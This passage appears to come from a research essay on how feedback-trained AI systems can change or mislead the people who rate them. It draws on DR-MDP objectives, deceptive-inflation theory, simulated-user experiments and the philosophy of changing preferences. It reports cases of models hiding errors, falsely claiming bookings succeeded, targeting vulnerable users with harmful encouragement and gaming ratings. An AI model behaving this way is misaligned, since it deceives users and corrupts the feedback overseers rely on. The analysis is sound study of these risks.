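| a rating for each message | the user, after each message | the latest message | real-time |
| one rating for a conversation | the user, at the end | every message | final-preference |
| comparisons of clips showing whole episodes | an observer, after watching | every step in the clip | final-preference, with the observer as the person |
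| preferences learned in advance and then kept fixed | the user, before the episode | every later step | initial-preference |
| comparisons of single replies | an annotator, after reading | one reply | final-preference or short-sighted, depending on what a step is |

### When the evaluator only watches

The observers and annotators in the table give feedback for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a system's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system by trial and error so that its behaviour scores higher on that model. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 version, people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues argue that if each clip shows a full episode, the method is closest to final-preference scoring. A viewer's opinion can shift while they watch, and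 they probably judge the whole clip by their final opinion. If a clip shows only part of an episode, their judgement doesn't cover the rest.

The viewer isn't a participant in the clip, so the agent's direct incentive is to influence the viewer, as Carroll and colleagues point out, although this may sometimes give it a reason to influence a participant too. Suppose an annotator reads a transcript of the chatbot's conversation with Bob. Converting Bob raises the score only if the annotator likes the transcript better for it, perhaps because Bob sounds happier at the end.

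### Single replies: tokens or turns

To train a language model with RLHF, developers usually have annotators compare two replies to the same message. Carroll and colleagues describe this in two ways, depending on what counts as a step. If each token the model writes (a word or part of a word) is a step, the annotator reads through an episode of many steps and judges it after the last one, which resembles final-preference scoring. If the whole reply is one step, the training resembles what they call myopic reward, which counts only the next step's reward.

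Carroll and colleagues admit that the first description stretches the idea of preference change by treating every token as something that could alter what the reader prefers. But what the training rewards doesn't depend on whether a step is a token or a whole reply. If reading the reply changes how the annotator judges it, the verdict comes from $\theta_1$ even when the reply is one step, and the short-sighted score is then a final-preference score with a horizon of 1. If reading changes nothing relevant, the annotator judges by the same preferences before and after, and the two descriptions agree again. The important question is therefore whether a reply can win approval by changing how its reader judges it. Carroll and colleagues think it can, for instance through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. They suggest understanding sycophancy, the tendency of language models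 to tell people what they want to hear, in this way.

The unit being scored helps show which incentives the training leaves out. For example, a model trained on single replies has no incentive to give up approval now to prepare the user for a later message.

### What the matches assume

Carroll and colleagues rely on three assumptions to connect a learned reward model with a DR-MDP objective. The first is that the state contains enough information to identify the person's cognitive state. A recommender with a long record of someone's clicks may come close. The second is that people share the same dynamics, so two people in the same situation and cognitive state would change in the same way. The third is that training covers a wide enough range of situations and cognitive states for the results to carry over to new users. When all three hold, a reward model that appears to have learned one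 function $R(s, a, s')$ has actually learned $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, with $\theta$ determined by when people gave their feedback.

A worked version of Bob's case shows what can happen without the first assumption. Suppose a company collects ratings from many Bobs, a fraction $p$ of whom are conspiracy theorists when they rate. The reward model sees only the agent's action, so it learns the average rating for each:

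$$\hat R(\text{influence}) = 100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$$

$$\hat R(\text{nothing}) = -100p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 110p$$

Influencing users has the higher average score if $p$ is above 11/31, about 35 per cent, so the trained agent then influences everyone. Below that figure it leaves everyone alone. The agent gains nothing from how any particular Bob changes, because the reward model would give the same score whoever he became, so his conversion is a side effect. But if the company keeps collecting new ratings from its users and retraining, that side effect affects later scores. Once the agent influences everyone, all the new ratings come from conspiracy theorists and $p$ rises to 1. If it starts out leaving everyone alone, $p$ falls to 0. The initial mixture of users therefore determines which Bob's preferences the company ends up serving.

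More generally, without these assumptions the reward model mixes the judgements of different people and different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring by one fixed reward function that may not belong to anyone. They expect such a score to create bad incentives too, since an accidental mixture is unlikely to balance the selves correctly. They therefore consider their matches a favourable reading of current practice.

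Coverage is especially important when developers stop updating the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, because the agent can't then change the people whose ratings trained the model. The agent is rewarded for a persuasive trick only if similar tricks worked on those people, or if the reward model overrates the trick for another reason. A new way of changing people could be very effective and still earn no reward until developers collect fresh ratings.

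Carroll and colleagues weaken the first assumption for annotators. The system doesn't need to observe an annotator's cognitive state as long as every annotator starts each item in the same state. Training can then find what earns the best final verdict on average. The weaker assumption is doubtful for a person who reads hundreds of replies from one system and gets used to its style. A language model judge that keeps no memory between items satisfies it much better.

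### Verdicts based on false beliefs

Because a cognitive state includes beliefs, an agent can also raise its final score by misleading the evaluator about what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case separately. Their evaluator has a fixed reward function but sees only part of what happens. Let $\vec s$ be the full sequence of states, $\vec O(\vec s)$ what the evaluator sees of it, and $G(\vec s)$ its true total reward by the evaluator's own standards. After seeing observations $\vec o$, the evaluator assigns probability $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$ to each sequence $\vec s'$ that might have occurred. The record then looks to them as though it is worth

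$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s')$$

Lang and colleagues show that, if the same events always produce the same observations, ordinary RLHF rewards the agent for $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ rather than $G$. In DR-MDP terms, $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is a final-preference score in which the agent can change the evaluator's beliefs but not their values. Unlike in Bob's case, there is a correct answer, $G$, which is what the evaluator would say if they knew everything.

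One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers here are illustrative. Installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −3, and a hidden failure −4, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried, and so values such a log at −2.

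| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't try | 0 | −2 |
| installs and shows any error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| installs and hides any error | 1 | 2 |

The assistant's best policy is to hide errors, although the user would be better off seeing them. Showing errors would score higher if the user were more suspicious and thought there was a more than 75 per cent chance that a log showing no errors meant a hidden failure.

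Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training can go wrong. $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ are the average true and apparent values of policy $\pi$. $\bar E^+(\pi)$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates records, counting records that aren't overestimated as zero, and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ is the corresponding average for underestimation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its $\bar E^+$ and apparent value are both higher than those of the truly best policy. It shows overjustification if its $\bar E^-$ and true value are both lower than those of the truly best policy. For example, an assistant shows overjustification if it fills the log with details the user doesn't want so that the user won't doubt its work.

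Their main theorem concerns cases where the truly best policy and the best-looking policy are different, in the sense that neither is optimal by the other's standard. It states that the best-looking policy must then show at least one of these two faults. The reason is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so the left side, $J_{\mathrm{obs}} - J$, is larger. The right side must be larger too, which requires a higher $\bar E^+$, a lower $\bar E^-$ or both. In the example, hiding errors raises $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 1. Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations with a synthetic evaluator, and in all four settings they report, ordinary RLHF learned a policy that was suboptimal under $J$ and showed one or both faults. *Mitigating Agentic Deception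 via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses the same difference to measure evaluation error.

The reward model may be part of the problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* points out that in this setting the reward model receives whole records during training but learns from the feedback of a person who saw only part of each. It can therefore learn to give high scores to failures that the person didn't see and would otherwise have marked down.

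Better information can correct an evaluator's false beliefs about what the agent did, but it may not reverse a change in their preferences. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between $J$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about its likely results. But influenced Bob can know everything the agent did and still give it +100 a step. If he approves only because he believes the conspiracy theories, correcting those beliefs might change his verdict, but telling him about the agent's conduct would not. So one can test for deception by showing evaluators the full record and asking them to rate the agent again.

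Even a fully informed and honest user can mispredict what will happen next when rating an assistant. *RLHS* (2025) calls this problem human misprediction and distinguishes it from the one that Lang and colleagues study. A user may understand everything an assistant said and did, but find out how badly its advice served them only after acting on it, too late to affect a rating given at the end of the conversation.

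### Experiments with simulated users

The most detailed experiments on training with user feedback come from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which also rated each reply from 1 to 10. The next round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

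Conversations lasted one or two turns, and the score was the average rating per reply. Nobody rated the conversation as a whole, so the training was closer to real-time or short-sighted scoring than to final-preference scoring. It is still useful evidence about what a model learns when users rate replies they have just read.

In the setting called therapy-talk, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage them because some gave high ratings to replies that did so. When only 2 per cent of users rated this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Such targeting is hard to detect, and the model trained with 2 per cent of such users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In a second setting, the model learned to agree strongly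 with users' political opinions, however extreme. In both settings, the model gamed the rating by learning what users already rewarded, and it did not need to change their preferences or beliefs.

The user's beliefs did change in the booking setting. An assistant tried to book a ticket or a hotel, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking at all. The false claim is an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because the simulated user gave a good rating to a booking that hadn't happened.

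The fourth setting comes closest to Bob's case. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling or smoking. After the first reply, the simulation randomly decided whether the user had gone ahead, with a probability that depended on the conversation so far. Users who had gone ahead reported a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The model's first reply therefore affected the state of the person who rated its second. But Williams and colleagues built this effect into the simulated users and call the setup unrealistic. The setup also doesn't distinguish a new liking for gambling from a good mood after winning.

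Williams and colleagues describe their results as feedback gaming, meaning that the model exploits flaws in how users give ratings. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects on users, such as changes in preferences or values. They accept that their results could also be described mathematically as changes in the user's reward function, but think feedback gaming is the more natural description. That seems right, at least for therapy-talk and political opinions, where the users' standards stayed the same.

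They also tried episodes of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and there wasn't much more harmful behaviour than in episodes of one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could learn to change someone gradually.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later trained a language model on longer conversations, in which it had to comfort people who were upset. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users, each with a background, a personality, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 updated the user's emotion score, which ranged from 0 to 100. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, and the final emotion score, divided by 100, was the reward for the whole conversation. On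 a similar benchmark, the best version raised the average score from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations ending below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent.

The evaluator's mood changed here, which counts as a change of cognitive state because $\theta$ includes moods. The experiment doesn't show any change in what the simulated users wanted. The reward also differs from a final-preference score, because it measures how users feel at the end, not how they judge the earlier replies. An agent scored this way gains by making people feel better, whatever they think of its methods. That was the purpose of the training, and for someone who is upset it may be a good one. But the score can't distinguish real comfort from flattery that works on DeepSeek-V3, which played the users in both training and testing unless the paper states otherwise. One passage also mentions using the current emotion score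 as a reward for each turn, which would bring the training closer to the real-time objective.

If one reply upsets the user and a later one calms them down, a single score at the end gives both replies the same credit. In similar training, *EIBench* (2026) addresses this by adding a reward for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. If this reward were the improvement since the previous turn, the rewards would add up to the total improvement over the conversation. They would help the agent learn faster without changing which final states score best. Whether or not the reward takes this form, the training directly rewards changes in the user's state.

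In customer service, the score may instead be an outcome. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training on events such as a purchase or a resolved issue, which become known after one of the customer's messages. The four questions help distinguish outcomes that look similar. A customer decides whether to buy after talking with the agent, so the agent can raise its score by persuading them. Changing the customer's mind doesn't help if a technician checks whether a fault is gone, but if the customer reports whether the issue is resolved, the agent might gain by convincing them that it is. The paper's agent also has the full conversation history as its state, so it has the memory that the best policy for a final-preference score can require.

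An outside judge can also evaluate a whole conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) used Google's Gemini Ultra to compare complete teaching conversations, the language-model version of comparing full clips. Models trained on these comparisons did significantly better, according to the same judge, than models trained one turn at a time. The agent could affect the judge only through the conversation's text, and the experiment didn't test whether the judge's preferences or beliefs shifted as it read.

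Longer conversations don't prevent a model from gaming its rating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model in conversations with simulated users, using the average score per reply as the reward. The model exploited some of the same weaknesses as in training on single replies, such as the reward model's tendency to give higher scores to several questions at once and to questions that offer a list of options. Because the scores came from a reward model, the trained model could gain without any change in the simulated users' preferences or beliefs.

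### Evidence from real people

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used feedback from real users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a message, and about 0.1 per cent of messages get one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive hearts. They then trained versions of a Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying the weight on predicted hearts. In a randomised live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7 per cent over the baseline, and a weight of 0.3 by 28 per cent.

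Each heart is attached to one message, so this training is closest to the single-reply case. But Han and colleagues observed that people often use hearts to end a conversation warmly. Such a heart may express how someone feels about the whole conversation, while the training credits only the last message. When the training gave hearts too much weight, the model learned to produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is a way of gaming the rating that can work without changing anyone's preferences or beliefs.

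The most visible difference between the versions was a more positive, bubbly tone. Users may have liked that tone from the start or come to like it through use. The number of hearts can't show which, because each group was reacting to different messages.

There is also evidence that training can mislead real annotators. According to Williams and colleagues, a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can teach language models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. The models changed the annotators' beliefs about whether an answer was correct, but presumably not their preference for correct answers.

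None of these experiments isolates a change of preferences in real people. They weren't designed to, so they don't show that such changes are rare either. A suitable experiment could randomly assign people to use one of two versions of an assistant for several weeks, then ask everyone to rate the same conversations, with full information about what the assistant did in each. A difference between the groups' ratings beyond chance would show that using the assistant had changed how people judge. Full information would make it unlikely that the difference came from false beliefs about what the assistant did. Repeating the ratings some weeks later would help separate a lasting change from a passing mood.

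## When a person's final verdict deserves weight

If such an experiment showed that several weeks with an assistant had changed how people judge it, a designer would still have to decide whether those people's new verdict is worth following. This kind of influence can be good, as when a tutor teaches a child to like fractions.

### Two stories with the same numbers

Diana's rewards, for example, are the same as Bob's, so an AI personal trainer scored by her final preferences does best by continuing to nudge her to exercise, although she resents it when she is tired. Many readers who object to what happened to Bob would welcome this, perhaps because energised Diana seems closer to the person she would like to be. Carroll and colleagues are less sure, because Diana may have good reason to want some peace and overriding her could be paternalistic.

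Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the agent should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Recall Carroll and colleagues' claim that no general scoring rule can do both. To see why, write a dictionary $f$ that translates "natural Bob" as "tired Diana", "influenced Bob" as "energised Diana" and "influence" as "nudge". Applied to Bob's DR-MDP, $M$, the dictionary produces Diana's. A rule that uses only the structure of a problem can't depend on what things are called, so its best policies must translate in the same way:

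$$\pi^*(f(M)) = f(\pi^*(M))$$

An agent following the rule cannot nudge Diana without also converting Bob. The real-time, initial-preference and final-preference objectives are all rules of this kind.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine one environment that starts at random in either Bob's story or Diana's, and conclude that any utility function must go wrong in at least one of them. As stated, this claim is too strong, because a utility function can refer to particular cognitive states. A designer could write one that uses natural Bob's ratings in his story and energised Diana's in hers. Carroll and colleagues accept that such tailored objectives are easy to write for toy examples, but they worry about open-ended systems. Anything a social media feed shows may shift someone's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and nobody can decide by hand, for every possible shift, which version of the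 person's preferences to trust.

The objection is that the model leaves out what makes the stories different. For example, perhaps the system lied to Bob, whereas Diana asked for the nudges last week when she was feeling fit. If the state records whether the agent's statements were true and whether the person agreed in advance, the dictionary no longer turns one problem into the other and the argument fails. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can capture everything relevant. They also think two such cases could produce the same numbers even if the designer had learned each self's reward function perfectly, especially if the ratings of different selves aren't comparable.

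A fuller description makes a better rule possible, but it doesn't fix the problem with final-preference scoring. Influenced Bob would still give the record +100 a step unless he minded having been lied to, and he probably doesn't think he was. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions directly rate changes from one cognitive state to another, so that people can express preferences about their own preferences. But under final-preference scoring, influenced Bob would rate his own conversion. Consent also leaves open which Diana should be the evaluator, because energised Diana agreed to the nudges and tired Diana wants to withdraw.

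### What hindsight can add

The best argument for using a person's final judgement is that some knowledge comes only with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which is the only way to find out what it is like. If Diana has never exercised regularly, her rating of −100 for a nudge is partly a guess about how the next hour will feel, and energised Diana no longer has to guess. Scoring by initial preferences would always rely on the earlier guess, and by that standard a child who hates reading lessons should never learn to read.

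*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes the philosopher L. A. Paul's definitions of two effects that an experience can have. An epistemic transformation teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without that kind of experience. A personal transformation substantially revises their core preferences or their sense of what it is like to be themselves. An epistemic transformation is a good reason to prefer the person's later verdict, because they know more when they give it, but a personal transformation alone is not, since a person can come to want different things without having learned anything.

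The same experience can both inform people and change their preferences. Having a child, for example, teaches people what parenthood is like and also changes what they care about. In principle, one could separate the two effects by giving the earlier self the new knowledge and asking for their opinion again. But if the knowledge comes only from the experience, nobody can run that test, and anyone who has the knowledge may also have the new preferences.

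The argument from experience is therefore strongest when the earlier objection rested on a mistaken prediction. Tired Diana's objection may have rested on one, but natural Bob's probably didn't. He can accept that he would enjoy being a conspiracy theorist and still object, because he doesn't want to believe false things.

### Approval that a nudge creates

Economists and lawyers have faced a similar problem with nudges, such as reminders, warnings and defaults, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein asks whether this means their judgement before or after the nudge.

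Often the answer doesn't matter, because the person welcomes the help both beforehand and afterwards. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text reminders. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic images on cigarette packets finally get him to quit. Diana resembles Ted if she signed up for the trainer because she knew she would otherwise stay on the couch.

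It isn't clear how common such cases are. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70 per cent said yes. In his reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) objects that this sets the bar very low and that the question was itself a nudge, because it began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves, and he cites a British betting firm whose customers could lock themselves out of their accounts. About 3,000 accounts a week were locked, out of 2.7 million online users, or roughly one in 900.

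Sunstein's harder cases lack agreement between the person's preferences before and after the intervention. Jonathan likes talking on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings make him stop, and he then can't imagine why anyone would do it. Mary's employer or government enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. She would have preferred an expensive plan with broad cover if that had been the default. Thomas accepts an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but he would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by having it.

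Mary approves of whichever default she gets, so no one can use her approval to choose the default. Sunstein concludes that someone has to look directly at which plan would be better for her. He still thinks later approval is a useful constraint. In another of his cases, a redesigned cafeteria gets Gretchen to eat salad, and if she disliked it, the redesign would fail the standard. He admits that this isn't entirely comforting when the nudge has changed what people like, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

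The constraint protects people less when their approval is easier to produce. A cafeteria manager can move the salads but can't do much to change Gretchen's tastes, so some redesigns will fail the constraint. An AI system that can shape what a person approves of is much less constrained, and the system that converts Bob satisfies the constraint completely.

Sugden doubts that there is a settled later judgement to consult. Thomas approves of the operation while he thinks of it as his doctor described it, but he may wish he had refused if he reads a website with the opposite emphasis on his way to the operating theatre. On this view, his preferences may not have changed at all, because they always depended on how someone presented the choice. An agent scored on final preferences may therefore not need to change the person in any lasting way if it controls the last few minutes before the verdict.

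Major life choices raise the same difficulty even if nobody is trying to change the person's preferences. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard of people's own judgment gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They think comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

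### Reasonable gladness and bad decisions

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives reasons to think that excluding verdicts that rest on manipulation or error would not be enough to make final judgement a good standard. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) starts with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. Harman expects to be glad tomorrow if she works, so she works, which looks like good reasoning. But she should not use the same reasoning to take a drug that would make her choose terribly and feel glad about it, because that gladness would be unreasonable.

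Harman's harder cases involve gladness that is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old considers having a baby now instead of waiting until she is older. If she has the baby, she will love the child and be glad it exists, without being confused or deceived about anything. Harman argues that the girl should still wait, and that her later gladness gives her no reason to think otherwise.

The case is a counterexample to a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse placed to judge by then, you should have it now. A matching principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. What it is reasonable to prefer can change, for example when you come to love someone. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child,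 and the fourteen-year-old doesn't yet have a child to love.

Harman's other main example concerns parents who decide not to treat their baby's deafness and later love the deaf adult their child has become. This example relies on the claim that deafness makes a life considerably worse, which many deaf people reject. The argument against the principle doesn't need that claim, because the fourteen-year-old is a counterexample on her own.

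In a note, Harman considers the proposal that, if you will be glad whichever option you choose, you should choose the one you will be more glad about. Final-preference scoring works in much the same way when the person would end up approving of whichever option the agent chose. Her counterexample is a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other children considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would love the child so much that she couldn't bear the thought of it not existing. She would never feel as strongly about having stopped at four. An agent scored by her final preferences would therefore have a reason to encourage a fifth child, because her love for the child would make her approve more strongly.

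Harman thinks later gladness can be evidence that a choice is right. In the paper example, things really will go better if the woman works, which explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is therefore a sign that working is the right choice. Harman thinks this is typical, but she lists several ways the inference can fail. The gladness may be unreasonable or depend on misleading evidence. It may also come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

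This test can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana is glad because she sleeps better and her back has stopped hurting, those benefits are also reasons for the nudge. But if Bob is glad because he believes false theories, his approval is based on misleading evidence, so the inference fails. Applying the test requires knowing why each of them approves, which can't be determined from the four rewards.

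Harman's examples mostly concern people deciding for themselves, whereas an assistant acts for someone else. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines the limits of "you'll be glad I did it" as a justification for decisions that may change who another person becomes. This justification is easier to abuse when deciding for someone else, because whoever predicts that the person will be glad may also benefit if they are, as a system scored by final preferences does.

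### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

In Derek Parfit's best-known case of this kind, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), someone offers to improve your life by making you addicted to a drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for an injection, and you will always have one available. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, although leaving the desire unsatisfied would soon become very painful. The case involves no mistake and no new attachment. If a life goes better the more strong desires it satisfies, the addiction is a great benefit, but Parfit expects almost nobody to agree that it is.

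The case counts most directly against adding up satisfaction moment by moment, as the real-time objective does. Parfit responded by looking at people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. That seems to favour a retrospective verdict, since an addict looking back could regret the whole arrangement. But an agent that can create a craving may also be able to create approval of a life spent satisfying it. Influenced Bob, for example, endorses the entire record, including the step that converted him.

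Parfit did not think that future desires are irrelevant now. According to Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Parfit criticised desire-based theories of reasons for failing to explain why our future reasons have authority over us in the present. A person who doesn't care today about next year's toothache still has a reason to see a dentist. But the toothache is coming whatever they want, whereas the craving exists only if someone accepts the offer.

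Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) is about choices that shape the preferences you will later judge them by. Suppose you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. The advice to choose what you will later approve of is useless here, because either way you will wish you had chosen differently.

| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
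|---|---|---|
| you, if you marry | 40 | 60 |
| you, if you stay single | 50 | 30 |

Bykvist argues that what you should prudently do doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. This excludes the 60 and the 50, which are ratings of a life not led, and leaves 40 for marriage and 30 for staying single. Final-preference scoring compares the same two numbers, so it recommends marriage, even though once married you would wish you were single. You can therefore regret the option with the higher final score, because the alternative is scored by the preferences it would have produced.

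Bykvist's point gives final-preference scoring some support, since it implies that an agent may ignore the opinions of a self who never comes to exist. But the agent can't ignore natural Bob on those grounds, because he exists at the start of the episode whatever the agent does.

### Giving every self a share

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person making a decision should rank the options by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value, rather than by the values of a single self. When a choice affects who the person will become, the average for each option includes the selves who would exist if the person chose it.

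In a simplified version for Bob, his initial self gets weight $w$, his final self gets $1-w$, and each rates the whole episode. Constant inaction scores $10H$, because Bob is natural at both ends. Constant influence scores

$$-100wH + 100(1-w)H = 100H(1 - 2w)$$

which is higher than $10H$ if $w$ is below 0.45. Natural Bob is safe only if he has at least 45 per cent of the weight, counting a tie as safe. No mixture of the two actions changes this threshold. Setting $w$ to 0 gives final-preference scoring and setting it to 1 gives initial-preference scoring, so the weights turn the choice between them into a matter of degree.

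The threshold is the same for Diana, so a rule that favours both natural Bob and energised Diana has to base the weights on something besides the ratings. Pettigrew considers several possible grounds, including that a past self who made sacrifices for a project may have a claim on the person who benefits, and that a future self may deserve more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one. Energised Diana shares nearly all of tired Diana's beliefs and commitments, so she could reasonably get more than the 55 per cent she needs. A conspiracy theorist who has broken with Bob's friends and most of Bob's earlier beliefs could get less.

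Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in setting their own weights. That is reasonable for someone deciding about their own life, but an assistant needs a source for the weights. If it asks Bob after influencing him, he will choose weights that favor his influenced self. Like final-preference scoring, the average also depends on the different selves' points being comparable.

### Whether produced approval counts

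These views differ mainly over whether a person's approval of an act counts in its favour when the act produced that approval. Harman discusses a strict principle on which it doesn't, because a fact that depends on doing something can't justify doing it. This principle would disqualify influenced Bob's verdict, but it would disqualify too much else, such as a person's gladness at having learned to read, which they wouldn't feel if they had never learned. Harman instead objects that there might be cases where a person should act but would reasonably prefer not to have acted, whether or not they acted. That preference wouldn't depend on the choice, so the principle couldn't explain why it is a bad guide. She leaves open whether such cases exist.

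What one should say instead depends on why approval matters at all. If satisfying people's desires is what makes their lives go well, then approval is part of the benefit, and it makes no difference where the desires came from. Someone who holds this view has to accept Parfit's addiction as an improvement or restrict which desires count. For Harman, later gladness matters as evidence that an act was good, and then its origin matters a great deal. The usual rule for updating on evidence shows how much:

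$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose an influence is as likely to be good as bad, and people approve of 80 per cent of good influences and 20 per cent of bad ones. Their approval then raises the probability that the influence was good from 50 to 80 per cent. If an agent is so persuasive that people approve of 95 per cent of both kinds, it gets much better ratings, but their approval leaves the probability at 50 per cent. Training an agent to maximize final approval pushes the two approval rates closer together whenever the agent can find ways of winning approval that work equally well for good and bad influences.

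On the evidential view, a person's approval can deserve weight even if the act itself produced it, as long as the act probably wouldn't have produced that approval had it been bad for the person. Exercise wins Diana over largely through effects she can feel, so if it injured her, she would probably stop wanting the nudges. Conspiracy theories can win Bob over whether or not they are true, so his approval is uninformative. Diana's would be just as uninformative if a trainer had learned to make her proud of exercising through an injury.

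## Changing the score to limit the incentive

A person's final approval stops being good evidence of how well an agent did once the agent has learned to produce that approval. A designer can change the score so that the agent gains less, or nothing, from producing it. All the available changes have drawbacks. Some lose the hindsight that made final preferences attractive, and others rule out help the person would have welcomed.

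### Sharing the verdict between two selves

The mildest change keeps the final self's ratings but counts them only in part. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the final self and $1-\alpha$ the weight on the initial self:

$$U_{\mathrm{mix}}(\xi) = \alpha\, U_{\mathrm{FR}}(\xi) + (1-\alpha)\, U_{\mathrm{IR}}(\xi)$$

This rule for Bob came from Pettigrew's averaging of selves. Natural Bob needed at least 45 per cent of the weight, so influence is best at any horizon once the final self has more than 55 per cent.

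The mixture restores some of the power to object that natural Bob loses when the agent is scored only by his final preferences. With a weight of 0.8 on final preferences, the agent still converts him, but it would leave him alone if he rated each act of influence below −350.

The threshold of 0.55 depends on Bob's numbers, however. If influenced Bob's ratings were $k$ times as large, the threshold would be $1.1/(1+k)$, which is 0.1 when $k$ is 10. An agent can therefore overcome any fixed weight on the person's initial self if it can make their final self enthusiastic enough.

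The rule does worse in the example where both selves want the agent to do nothing but one gives higher ratings. One self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while the other rates them 25 and 20. Influencing the person once, at the last step, gains $20\alpha H - 5$ points over inaction, so in a ten-step episode the agent does so whenever the final self has more than 2.5 per cent of the weight. Mixing also doesn't help Derek, who can be ambitious at the start and end of an episode but spend the time between as an unhappy poet. And if Bob starts the episode as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one whatever the weights are.

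### Correcting for how generous each self is

One could instead measure each final self's ratings against a benchmark of its own. As before, $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ earns on average when $R_\theta$ scores every step. An inaction correction subtracts what the final self would have given to doing nothing:

$$U_{\mathrm{FR}}(\xi) - V_{\theta_H}(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}})$$

A best-case correction subtracts the most that the final self could have given to any policy:

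$$U_{\mathrm{FR}}(\xi) - \max_{\pi} V_{\theta_H}(\pi)$$

Carroll and colleagues don't consider either correction, but their examples show what each would do. The table gives scores over ten steps, assuming that three units of water is the highest target the agent can give Charlie.

| Case | Policy | Final-preference score | With inaction correction | With best-case correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
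| Generous self | never influence | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous self | influence at the last step only | 245 | −5 | −5 |
| Bob | never influence | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | influence throughout | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Charlie | leave him alone | −10 | 0 | −9 |
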